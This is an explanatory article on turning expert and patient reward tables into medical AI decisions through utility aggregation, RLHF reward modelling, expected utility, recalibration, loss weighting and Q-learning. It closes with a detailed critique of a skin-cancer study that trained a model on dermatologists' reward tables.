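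The choice of weights changes which option is best for the lesion with a 20% chance of melanoma. If a needless excision counts equally for all three experts, as in the last table, excision wins with a total gain of 3.6, against 0.75 for monitoring and 0 for dismissal. If excising a melanoma counts equally instead, with a value of 10 for everyone, monitoring wins with 0.6, and excision falls to −3.3. In the original units, dismissal would win if Baker counted 20 times as much as each of the others. The experts' answers are the same each time, and no calculation can show which weights are fair. Choosing a common unit is therefore a judgement about how much each person's gains and losses should count.

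### Why shared probabilities help

Experts may also disagree about how likely the disease is. Mongin showed that, under certain technical assumptions, a version of Harsanyi's unanimity condition leads to a contradiction unless the individuals have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

Mongin (2017) traces part of the problem to "spurious unanimity", where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Suppose one doctor gives a lesion a 3% chance of being melanoma and would excise above 2%, while another gives it a 40% chance and would excise above 30%. Both recommend excision, but they disagree about the facts and the values. If they accepted a calibrated estimate of 10%, only the first would still recommend excision, and at 1% neither would.

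A diagnostic AI can make aggregation easier by giving everyone the same probabilities, so the group only has to combine its members' utilities. This works only if the members accept those probabilities, because distrust of the AI, as well as a person's utilities, can affect the threshold they ask for.

### Models fitted to pooled choices

Developers can also skip individual tables and fit one model to everyone's pooled choices. Chatbot developers often do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for predicting choices from scores is the same logit as in a choice experiment.

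Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ and the model does not account for who made each choice, it ranks the options by their Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to each of the others, averaged over all the others.

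Suppose five patients compare three actions. Three prefer excision to monitoring and monitoring to dismissal. The other two prefer monitoring to dismissal and dismissal to excision. Excision wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. Monitoring wins 40% of its comparisons with excision and all of those with dismissal, an average of 70%. The fitted model therefore ranks monitoring first, although three of the five patients prefer excision. If the developer removed dismissal, which is no patient's first choice, the model would rank excision first.

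The three patients who want excision could get it by falsely claiming to prefer dismissal to monitoring. Monitoring's average would then fall to 40%, and excision would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that respondents may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. This seems a smaller danger in a medical survey than the other effects, because few respondents would know how the developer planned to use their answers.

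Pooling comparisons also loses information about how strong each preference is. Suppose eight patients slightly prefer monitoring, by 1 unit each, and two strongly prefer excision, by 10 units each. On a common scale, excision has the higher total, 20 to 8, but patients choose monitoring in 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone. A method can recover it if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same suitable distribution for every option. That seems unlikely in medicine, since a patient who especially fears melanoma will probably like excision more than the average patient does, and dismissal less.

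They don't conclude that strong preferences should always prevail. Giving less weight to extreme views can leave out a minority with a great deal at stake, but it can also protect everyone else from a few extreme respondents.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) responds to the Borda result with a method that targets average utility directly. The method assumes a kind of symmetry in how preferences vary, which holds in mixed logit models, where the weights differ between people. That extra assumption may be reasonable, but the method still produces a single ranking.

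Other methods report how much people disagree. When respondents split evenly between excision and dismissal, an ordinary reward model gives the two actions nearly equal scores, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this problem and discusses models that estimate both an average score and a variance for each option. A developer could then see when an action with a middling average is rated very highly by some people and very poorly by others.

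Siththaranjan and colleagues had already tested this idea on ratings of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in value their model could attribute to the answers themselves rather than to unseen differences between ratings. The share was 89% for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labelling which was which. The model thus detected an unlabelled conflict but did not identify its cause, so a medical developer would still have to find out whether patients disagreed about cancer, scars or something else.

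They also tried scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated range instead of by an average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, one such model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard model trained on the same data. The medical equivalent would favour actions that no group finds very bad, which may be sensible but is a value judgement.

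If the developer knows who gave each answer, a model can learn individual preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of basic scoring functions from data and gives each respondent their own weights on them. One function might penalise missed cancers and another needless procedures, but the learned functions may not have such clear meanings. A separate voting rule combines the individual scores, and a developer can replace it without changing the rest of the system. This makes the choice of rule explicit, but Arrow's theorem still applies to it.

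Such methods need more data from each person, and usually a record of who gave which answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises average reward across types of people, and notes that finding this policy may require labels that datasets often lack. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses anonymous feedback, which matters in medicine because patients may not want their answers linked to them. These methods are mostly general-purpose, and how well they would work on medical reward tables is an open question.

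### Error or a real difference in values?

Averaging makes sense when people are estimating the same thing and make independent mistakes. If three dermatologists each have an 80% chance of correctly saying whether a lesion is melanoma, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Condorcet proved that this probability approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as each member is more often right than wrong. But his result doesn't apply to the trade-off between scars and missed cancers if no single trade-off is correct.

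Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how to treat disagreement depends on why developers consult people. If respondents are standing in for the designers, disagreement is noise. If they are providing evidence, a majority vote can be suitable for a medical fact, while percentages are better for describing what a community thinks. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, the method of combining their answers has to be fair as well as accurate. Coyne recommends separating these tasks instead of using one procedure for all of them. Developers of a skin cancer system would then handle answers to "Is this melanoma?" differently from answers to "How many needless excisions are worth one melanoma found?"

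Some disagreement arises because the question lacks information or is ambiguously worded. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question had one of these flaws, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. This suggests that researchers should check whether everyone has the same information before concluding that their values differ. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians were grading answers, not stating how they weighed harms and benefits.

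The same analysis found that consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their grades. Physicians might still have different values that affect their grades only in certain cases. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the variation came from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician graded the same case twice, but such inconsistency can be large. In a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

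Some people form a preference only while answering the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should find out how stable each person's preference is before deciding how to combine the answers. Averaging many unstable answers may produce a precise number that represents nobody's considered view.

A developer can investigate whether a disagreement reflects a mistake or a difference in values by giving everyone the same facts, repeating the questions later, and showing people what their answers imply. For example, Baker's threshold of 50% means leaving in place a lesion with a 45% chance of being melanoma. If this surprises Baker, who then changes the numbers, the original disagreement was at least partly a mistake. If Baker understands the consequence and gives the same answer a month later, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in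 values. A system could then store more than one table and let each patient choose, instead of applying a 10% threshold to everyone.

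## Turning a table into a decision rule or a training objective

A developer can apply a finished reward table in three main ways. The first leaves the trained model unchanged and uses its probabilities to calculate the expected reward of each action. The system multiplies the action's reward under each possible diagnosis by that diagnosis's probability, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. The second is loss weighting, which makes more serious errors count for more during training. The third is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward according to the table. For a single lesion, reinforcement learning should usually lead to the same decision as the first method.

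### Choosing the action with the highest expected utility

Suppose a lesion has a 12% chance of being melanoma, 8% of being basal cell carcinoma and 80% of being a nevus. The earlier hypothetical table gives the value of each action compared with dismissing the lesion, in units of one needless excision.

| True condition | Probability | Excise | Monitor | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 12% | 19 | 12.5 | 0 |
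| Basal cell carcinoma | 8% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Nevus | 80% | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 1.80 | 1.54 | 0 |

Excision scores 0.12 × 19 + 0.08 × 4 − 0.80 × 1 = 1.80, the highest of the three actions. The patient should therefore have the excision, even though the most probable diagnosis is a nevus and the best action for a nevus is to dismiss it. Elkan considers this the essence of cost-sensitive decisions and gives an example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

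Some developers use a series of thresholds instead of the full calculation. Barata and colleagues' system first checked whether the chance of melanoma was above the threshold for excision. If not, it checked the total chance of malignancy, and then the chances of basal cell carcinoma and of actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition.

Such a hierarchy only approximates expected utility. Separate thresholds can miss a lesion whose smaller risks add up, and a threshold on the total chance of malignancy treats every cancer alike.

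### Correcting the probabilities first

Expected utility leads to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose lesions like this patient's really have a 6% chance of melanoma and a 4% chance of basal cell carcinoma, half the model's estimates. Excision then has an expected utility of 0.40 and monitoring about 0.65, so monitoring is better.

The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the developer compares the model's predicted probabilities with outcomes in a set of patients and adjusts the probabilities to match. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for decisions between two actions, recalibrating and then applying the threshold from the utilities is the best possible rule that uses only the model's probabilities. Moving the threshold instead can work equally well. If 10% of lesions with a predicted risk of 20% turn out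 to be cancer, a clinic that wants to act at a real risk of 10% can act when the predicted risk is 20% or more, provided that higher predicted risks never correspond to lower real ones.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that when there is a single decision threshold, the predicted risk only has to be on the same side of it as the real risk. At a 5% threshold, for example, predicting 90% when the real risk is 60% does no harm. But a system that serves patients with thresholds from 2% to 40% needs good calibration across that whole range.

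A model can also become poorly calibrated when it moves to a new clinic, because developers often train medical models on data with a larger share of disease than doctors see in practice. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose melanomas made up 20% of the lesions in the training data (odds of 0.25) but make up only 2% of those in the clinic (odds of about 0.02). The correction multiplies the odds for each lesion by 0.02/0.25, or about 0.08. A predicted chance of 30% then becomes 3.4%, so a patient with a 5% threshold should no longer have the excision. This assumes that melanomas and moles look the same in both places and differ only in how common they are.

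### Weighting errors during training

A classifier usually trains by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A melanoma image adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave melanoma a 90% probability, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. Loss weighting multiplies each image's loss by a number that represents how bad the error would be.

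Suppose melanomas count 19 times as much as nevi in training. In a group of 100 similar lesions with 5 melanomas, the melanomas have a total weight of 95, equal to that of the 95 nevi, so an ideal model learns to give each lesion a 50% chance of being melanoma. The default cutoff of 50% then corresponds to a real chance of 5%, which is the threshold the weights imply. Elkan proves an equivalent result for changing the mix of training examples, so keeping only one in 19 of the nevi would have the same effect.

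Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decisions from the model's probabilities. One reason is that changing the mix of training cases had little effect on the standard methods of the time, such as decision trees. Neural networks can respond more strongly, but their probabilities then no longer match the real ones. If a developer forgets this and applies a 5% threshold to the weighted model, the 19-to-1 ratio of B to H is counted twice, and the system will excise when the real chance is only about 0.3%, as though B were 361 (19 × 19) times H. Weighting is more useful when a model is too simple to get all the probabilities right, because it improves the fit where errors matter most.

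One weight per condition can't represent a whole table, since the harm also depends on what the system chooses. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a full table of penalties to train a model for emergency departments. The penalty grows with the number of urgency levels between the correct level and the chosen one, and is larger when a patient is rated as less urgent than they are. The training loss includes the expected penalty, calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each level. On its own, this term would push the model to put 100% on whichever level had the lowest expected penalty, but the paper combines it with a standard classification loss. It also trains a confidence score that lets the system pass doubtful cases on for further assessment.

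*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) multiplies the loss by 20 when the model's current best guess for a malignant lesion is benign, by 5 for the opposite error, and by 1 otherwise. On a public set of skin images, ordinary training missed 39.1% of malignant lesions, weighting each class by its rarity missed 25.7%, and the new method missed 18.2%. Compared with a method that concentrates on hard images, the new method reduced missed malignant lesions from 121 to 56 and raised false alarms from 176 to 252, which is only about 1.2 extra false alarms per extra malignant lesion found. These counts need caution because the small rise in total errors, from 410 to 417, doesn't seem to match the fall in reported accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1%.

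More seriously, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did not try a lower threshold on the ordinary model. That would also have caught more cancers, so the experiment can't show that a new loss was necessary. The multipliers are also hard to interpret as values. With just two classes, they push the stated chance of cancer towards 50% for any lesion whose real chance is between about 5% and 83%. Lesions with very different risks can therefore get similar scores, making the system hard to adjust later for a patient with another threshold. When the researchers reduced the multiplier for false alarms to 1, the model missed only 3.6% of malignant lesions, but apparently by calling most lesions malignant.

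### How Q-learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. For skin lesions, the state is the information about the lesion, the actions are to excise, monitor or dismiss, and the reward is the table's entry for the chosen action and the true condition. The aim is to maximize the total reward over a run of cases, called an episode.

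Q-learning does this by estimating a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. It is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. Once these numbers are accurate, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest Q. They begin as arbitrary guesses, and the model updates one after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + k × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

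Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The learning rate k determines how far each experience moves the estimate.

Suppose γ is 0, k is 0.1, and the current estimate for excising lesions like the patient's is 1.5. If the next such lesion is a nevus, the reward is −1 and the estimate falls to 1.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1.5) = 1.25. If it is a melanoma, the reward is 19 and the estimate rises to 3.25. Nevi are much more common, so the estimate often falls a little and occasionally rises a lot. After thousands of lesions with the same probabilities as the patient's, it fluctuates around 1.80, the expected utility in the table.

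Real images are never identical, so a model can't store a separate number for each one. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q from a description of the state. Barata and colleagues gave theirs the classifier's seven probabilities and its extracted image features. The network stored 10,000 past steps in a replay buffer and trained on samples from them. It sometimes chose actions at random to test whether they were better than estimated. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplied the value of the next state so that the training target didn't shift at every step.

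Random exploration is less important with labelled images than in a game. A player sees only the result of the move they made, whereas a developer who knows the true diagnosis can look up the reward for every action.

### Why Q-learning often gives the same answer

When Q-learning has finished, each Q is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = expected reward of a in s + γ × expected value of max Q(s′, a′)

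Excising one person's mole has no effect on which lesion the system sees next. In that case, the second term is the same for excising, monitoring and dismissing. Call it C. The expected reward is the sum, over all conditions c, of the probability of c times the table's utility U for that condition and action, so

Q(s, a) = Σ P(c | s) × U(c, a) + C.

Adding the same constant C to every action's Q-value doesn't change which action is best. If future lesions are worth 0.5 each on average and γ is 0.9, then C is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5. The patient's Q-values are 6.30 for excision, 6.04 for monitoring and 4.50 for dismissal, and the gaps between them are the same as before.

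So reinforcement learning and expected utility choose the same action if the probabilities are calibrated, both methods have the same information, and the Q-network has learned well. Barata and colleagues report that the number of lesions in an episode had only a marginal effect on performance, as we would expect from this argument.

### When the two methods differ

Q-learning can correct for a poorly calibrated classifier because it uses the rewards from real diagnoses. If the patient's real chance of each cancer is half the classifier's estimate, the Q-values will favour monitoring, while the table applied to the uncorrected probabilities will favour excision. Recalibrating the probabilities removes this advantage.

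A Q-network may also receive information that the probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of melanoma to two equally large groups of lesions, but the true rates are 2% and 18%. The model is calibrated because 10% is correct on average. If all the other lesions are nevi, excising both groups gains 1.0 unit per lesion, while excising only the second group gains 1.3 units per lesion, averaged over both groups. A Q-network that receives image features might learn to tell the groups apart.

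A classifier can give the same score to patients with different risks, and a better classifier could tell them apart. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error "grouping loss" and show that it matters most for cases near the decision threshold. They compared several remedies using six pretrained models and 14 hate speech datasets. Retraining part of the model, or training a second model on its inputs and outputs, improved decisions more than recalibration alone. But one way of training a second model took about ten million times as much computing time as the simplest recalibration. Their formulas help a developer estimate in advance whether the extra training is worthwhile. The experiments were not medical, though the theory applies to any decision between two actions.

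Other lesions on the same patient can provide further information. In one scenario, Barata and colleagues divided each lesion's features by the patient's average, which helps to show when a mole is unlike the others. A classifier could use this context to produce better probabilities. The decisions about the lesions also become linked if the patient's values depend on the total number of scars, for example if a fourth scar is worse than the first. Excising one mole then changes the value of excising the next, so a separate calculation for each lesion can give the wrong answer.

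### Repeat screening as a real sequence

The equivalence also fails when today's action changes what doctors can learn or do later. For example, the value of 12.5 for monitoring a melanoma depends on a later decision. If a follow-up photograph leads to excision for 85% of melanomas, excision at that stage is worth only 15 because of the delay, and the visit itself reduces the value by 0.2, then monitoring is worth 0.85 × 15 − 0.2, or about 12.5. This calculation is easy to do by hand for one follow-up visit but not for a lifetime of screening.

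In *Optimizing risk-based breast cancer screening policies with reinforcement learning*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2022) developed Tempo, a system that recommends when each woman should have her next mammogram, from six months to three years away in six-month steps. A longer interval means fewer mammograms, but it may delay the discovery of a cancer and it delays the next update of the woman's risk estimate. Her risk at the next visit therefore can't be treated as a constant C.

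Yala's notes on the *Tempo* code describe the reward as balancing the number of mammograms per year against how many months earlier the policy would find a cancer. Hospital records contain risk scores only for the dates when women had mammograms, so the researchers first trained a network to estimate the risk in between. They then trained the policy on simulated schedules.

Tempo's policy takes as input the woman's risk and the desired balance between early detection and the number of mammograms. It is trained with envelope Q-learning across the whole range of balances, so a clinic can choose a different one without retraining. This makes Tempo a preference-conditioned model.

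Yala and colleagues trained Tempo on data from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on other patients there and at hospitals in Atlanta, Sweden and Taiwan. MIT News' *Seeing into the future* reports that on the Swedish data, Tempo found cancers earlier than annual screening while using 25% fewer mammograms. The tests were simulations based on past records, and they assumed that a mammogram could find a cancer up to 18 months before its actual diagnosis. Tempo also did better than current guidelines when the researchers assumed 6 or 12 months. The reward counts mammograms but leaves out the harm of false positives, so its trade-off between early detection and screening differs from a patient's trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms.

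Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use questionnaires to set the balance for each patient over several stages of treatment. They estimate a weight w between 0 and 1 from the patient's answers and score each outcome as

w × efficacy + (1 − w) × toxicity,

with toxicity scored so that higher is better. A patient with a weight of 0.8 cares four times as much about efficacy as about toxicity. The method works out the best rule for the last stage first and then moves backwards, and patients can give new answers at each stage. The rules take the form of decision trees, which doctors can read. Zhong and Wang have tested it only in simulations, where the researchers know each patient's true preferences, so it isn't clear how well real questionnaire answers would work.

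### Choosing between the methods

| | Expected utility | Loss weighting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the table | Recalculate | Usually retrain | Retrain, unless preferences are an input |
| A different table for each patient | Easy | Impractical | Possible if preferences are an input |
| Checking a recommendation | Multiply and add | Hard, because costs distort the probabilities | Hard, because Q mixes probabilities with values |
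| Linked decisions over time | Only if someone works out later steps | Not designed for this | Main strength |

For a single decision about a lesion, expected utility with recalibrated probabilities seems the best starting point. It also works when the developer can't retrain the model, for example because another company runs it. And a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can see whether they disagree with the probabilities or the utilities. A Q-value doesn't show this, because a value of 1.80 could come from a high chance of melanoma and a modest benefit from excision, or from a lower chance and a larger benefit.

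An error in the table can lead to a wrong decision with any of these methods. In the patient's case, raising the value of monitoring a melanoma from 12.5 to 15 would make monitoring slightly better than excision, at 1.84 against 1.80. With expected utility, the developer can try dozens of alternative tables in seconds to find which numbers change the decision, whereas with reinforcement learning each new table may require another training run.

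Evidence on how much errors in the reward matter in reinforcement learning is limited. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) warns that when models learn from past records and can't safely try new treatments, their behaviour depends heavily on the reward. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that orders diagnostic tests using a table of prices. Retraining it with prices changed by up to about 7% had little effect on its diagnoses or spending, but people's answers about medical harms can easily differ by a factor of ten.

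Before training, a developer can at least calculate the threshold that a two-action table implies. *ARIADNE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to confirm or reject suspected narrowings in images of the heart's arteries. The reward is 50 for confirming a real narrowing, −50 for rejecting a real one, 10 for rejecting a false one and −10 for confirming a false one. B is 50 − (−50) = 100 and H is 10 − (−10) = 20, so the threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. The designers intended the large penalty for misses to ensure high sensitivity, but if each decision affects only its own reward, the best policy under this table would reject a suspected narrowing with a 15% chance of being real.

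### Judging a model at a stated trade-off

However a developer builds a system, they need to know whether its decisions serve people with a particular trade-off. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for this, called net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts with the share of patients who are true positives and subtracts the share who are false positives, after converting false positives into the same unit:

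net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the person's decision threshold, so at 10% each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive.

Vickers and colleagues imagine a test for high-grade prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. If 10% of the men tested have the cancer, the net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.03. This is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The table compares the test with giving every man a biopsy. Giving nobody a biopsy always has a net benefit of 0.

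| Threshold | Net benefit of the test, per 100 men | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone, per 100 men | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 | Biopsy for everyone |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 | Test |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 | Test |
| 40% | −2.0 | −50 | Biopsy for nobody |

The test is the best choice only for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A man with a 5% threshold would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy, because the test misses too many cancers given his values. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, since it is the same in every row.

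A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Researchers sometimes reduce the curve to one number. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, adds up the net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 50%. This gives every threshold equal weight, which is another hidden value judgement. If most patients have thresholds below 10%, a model could score well overall and still perform poorly for them.

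When there are several conditions and actions, the evaluator can look up the utility of each decision the system makes on a test set and average them. To compare systems trained on different tables, the evaluator needs to score them all with the same table, and a system will tend to look best when scored with the table it was trained on.

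## The skin cancer study that trained an AI on dermatologists' tables

Barata and colleagues trained a skin cancer model on a reward table that dermatologists had written, then tested whether it helped other dermatologists. The model recognised many more melanomas than an ordinary model trained on the same images. Their comparisons suggest that, for simple decisions, changing a threshold gives much the same benefit without retraining.

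### From the table to the model

The study started with an ordinary classifier and 10,015 training images from HAM10000, a public collection of photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The classifier gives a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Two are cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma), one is the precancerous group that includes actinic keratosis, and four are benign: nevi, benign keratinocytic lesions, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. Training gave rare diagnoses extra weight so that the classifier would do well on average across all seven, but it did not account for how harmful each error was.

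Three dermatologists on the research team, Harald Kittler, Philipp Tschandl and Veronica Rotemberg, agreed on the main reward table in advance. The table has a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each predicted one, and its rewards and penalties depend on the type of skin cancer. A second model, a deep Q-network, received the classifier's probabilities and image features and learned which diagnosis had the highest expected reward.

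Both models then diagnosed 1,511 test images from six countries. Pathologists had established the diagnosis in 786 cases. Most of the others were lesions that had not changed in more than 18 months of follow-up or that experts agreed were unremarkable.

### More cancers recognised, more errors overall

| | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised, of 171 | 105 (61.4%) | 136 (79.5%) |
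| Basal cell carcinomas recognised, of 93 | 74 (79.6%) | 81 (87.1%) |
| Average accuracy across the seven diagnoses | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Images misclassified, of 1,511 | 298 | 333 |
| Share of all images classified correctly | 80.3% | 78.0% |

Most of the additional melanomas were ones that the ordinary model had called nevi, which is the most dangerous confusion in the table.

Barata and colleagues write that the model maintained its accuracy. That is true of the average of its accuracies for each diagnosis, which gives the 171 melanomas as much weight as the 908 nevi. Recognising one more melanoma raises melanoma accuracy by 1/171, while misclassifying one more nevus lowers nevus accuracy by 1/908. The average could therefore rise even though the model misclassified 35 more images.

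The extra errors seem acceptable. The reward-trained model recognised 38 more cancers, so it must have misclassified 73 more of the other 1,247 lesions, or about two for each additional cancer. If all 73 were needless excisions, anyone with a threshold below about 34% would accept the trade-off. Some errors were probably less serious than a needless excision, such as mistaking one benign condition for another, though others may have been missed precancerous lesions.

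This comparison can't show whether the second model was necessary. The researchers could have applied the same reward table directly to the ordinary model's probabilities. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the dermatologists' values and how much from training another network.

### Less confident, but perhaps not better calibrated

Barata and colleagues also report that reward training reduced the AI's overconfidence. Their measure was Shannon entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities:

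H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the seven diagnoses. Entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis gets 100%, and about 2.8 bits when all seven get equal shares. The median was 0.30 bits for the ordinary model, roughly equivalent to a 95% and 5% split between two diagnoses. For the reward-trained model it was 1.46 bits, close to a split of 50%, 30% and 20% among three. Among the images each model got wrong, the median was 1.13 bits for the ordinary model and 1.81 bits for the reward-trained one. However, the reward-trained model was less uncertain about the melanomas it recognised.

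Entropy doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores how often the model is right. The ordinary model was probably overconfident, since it typically put about 95% on one diagnosis but was correct for only 80% of images. The reward-trained model may be underconfident, as it would be if it typically puts about 50% on its first choice and is right 78% of the time. Medians aren't enough to confirm this. A proper test would group the predictions by stated probability and check what fraction of each group was correct.

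The second model's percentages are also hard to interpret. A Q-network's outputs are expected rewards, which have to be converted into percentages. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each output and divides by the total. Outputs of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%. If the dermatologists had written every number in their table ten times larger, the outputs would be 20 and 10, and the percentages would be over 99.99% and under 0.01%, although the best diagnosis would be the same. So if Barata and colleagues used softmax, the model's apparent confidence depends partly on the arbitrary size of the numbers in the table.

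### Eighty-nine dermatologists with and without AI

The researchers then ran an online study with 89 dermatologists recruited through the International Society of Dermoscopy. Participants diagnosed each image and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, excise or locally treat the lesion. They then saw percentages from one of the two models and answered again. They completed 613 tests of ten images each between November 2022 and February 2023.

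| | No AI | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Optimal management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Optimal management, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

MedUni Vienna, Kittler's university, described the rise from 68.0% to 79.9% as 12 percent in its press release *Skin cancer diagnosis* (2023). DEEC, the electrical and computer engineering department at Barata's university in Lisbon, correctly called it twelve percentage points. The relative increase is about 17.5%.

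More than half of that rise also occurred with the ordinary model. Some of the rise may have come from looking at each image a second time, since the answer without AI always came first. This would affect both models equally, so the difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of what the rewards contributed.

The difference is 14.5 percentage points for melanoma recognition but only 3.6 points for optimal management of all lesions. The confidence intervals for management overlap (58.0–65.3% and 61.7–68.9%), and the reported significance tests compare each model with no AI, not with the other model. Some of the management difference could therefore be due to chance.

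The mix of images also favoured the reward-trained model. Each batch of ten contained two melanomas, three nevi and one example of each other diagnosis, so melanomas made up 20% of the images, compared with 11% of the full test set. At that share, the 14.5-point gain on melanomas adds about 2.9 points to the overall rate of correct diagnoses, most of the 4.6-point difference between the models. In a clinic where 1% of lesions are melanomas, the same gain would add about 0.15 points. It would be just as valuable to each patient with melanoma, but the overall percentages in the table would not apply to that clinic.

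The researchers defined "optimal management" as excising melanomas and basal cell carcinomas, treating precancerous lesions locally and dismissing everything else. By this measure, dismissing a melanoma and monitoring a harmless mole each count as one suboptimal decision, although the reward table was meant to treat such errors differently. Scoring the dermatologists' choices with the experts' rewards would have better tested whether decisions improved by the experts' standards.

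Barata and colleagues suggest that dermatologists did better because the reward-trained model was less overconfident. A simpler explanation is that it recognised more melanomas and the dermatologists followed its predictions. On its own, the ordinary model recognised 61.4% of melanomas in the full test set, and dermatologists using it recognised 69.4%. For the reward-trained model, the figures were 79.5% and 83.9%. Most of the difference between the two groups of dermatologists' answers was therefore already present between the models. Showing some dermatologists the ordinary model's predictions with reduced confidence would help separate the two explanations.

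Few research teams test how doctors perform with a model. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 93 papers from 2023 on AI and melanoma. Only three compared dermatologists with and without AI, while most compared one AI system with another.

### Excise or dismiss

Barata and colleagues asked 12 dermatologists experienced in treating skin tumours to supply both rewards and thresholds for three clinical scenarios, so that the two could be compared. Two dermatologists left out some thresholds, so the comparison uses the other ten. The dermatologists wrote the numbers themselves, and the methods section mentions no standard gamble, regret scale or other structured questions.

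In each scenario, the study compared a newly trained Q-network with a threshold rule applied to the ordinary model's probabilities. The baseline was a "naive" rule that acts on the ordinary model's most probable diagnosis. This was a weak baseline. *Predicting the clinical management of skin lesions using deep learning* had already reported in 2021 that a model trained to predict management directly was significantly more accurate than one that predicted the diagnosis first and inferred the management from it.

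The first scenario had only two actions, excision and dismissal, and counted precancerous lesions as malignant. The researchers ran it separately with each expert's numbers and averaged the results.

| | Naive | Thresholds | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions excised | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Melanomas excised | 68.4% | 85.4% | 82.5% |

The naive rule excised more melanomas than the ordinary model recognised, because a melanoma mistaken for another cancer is still excised. Thresholds and rewards both did much better than the naive rule, and the difference between them for melanoma was not statistically significant, as the theory predicts when each decision affects only its own reward. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that both methods work by moving the operating point, so detecting more cancers also produces more false positives.

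The experts' thresholds seem to have produced more varied results than their reward tables. The confidence interval for the share of malignant lesions excised was 80.9% to 96.9% with thresholds and 83.4% to 92.5% with rewards. The experts may have agreed more about harms and benefits than about thresholds, or the Q-networks may not have responded fully to differences between the tables. Comparing the threshold implied by each expert's two-action table with the one that expert stated would help to show which explanation is right.

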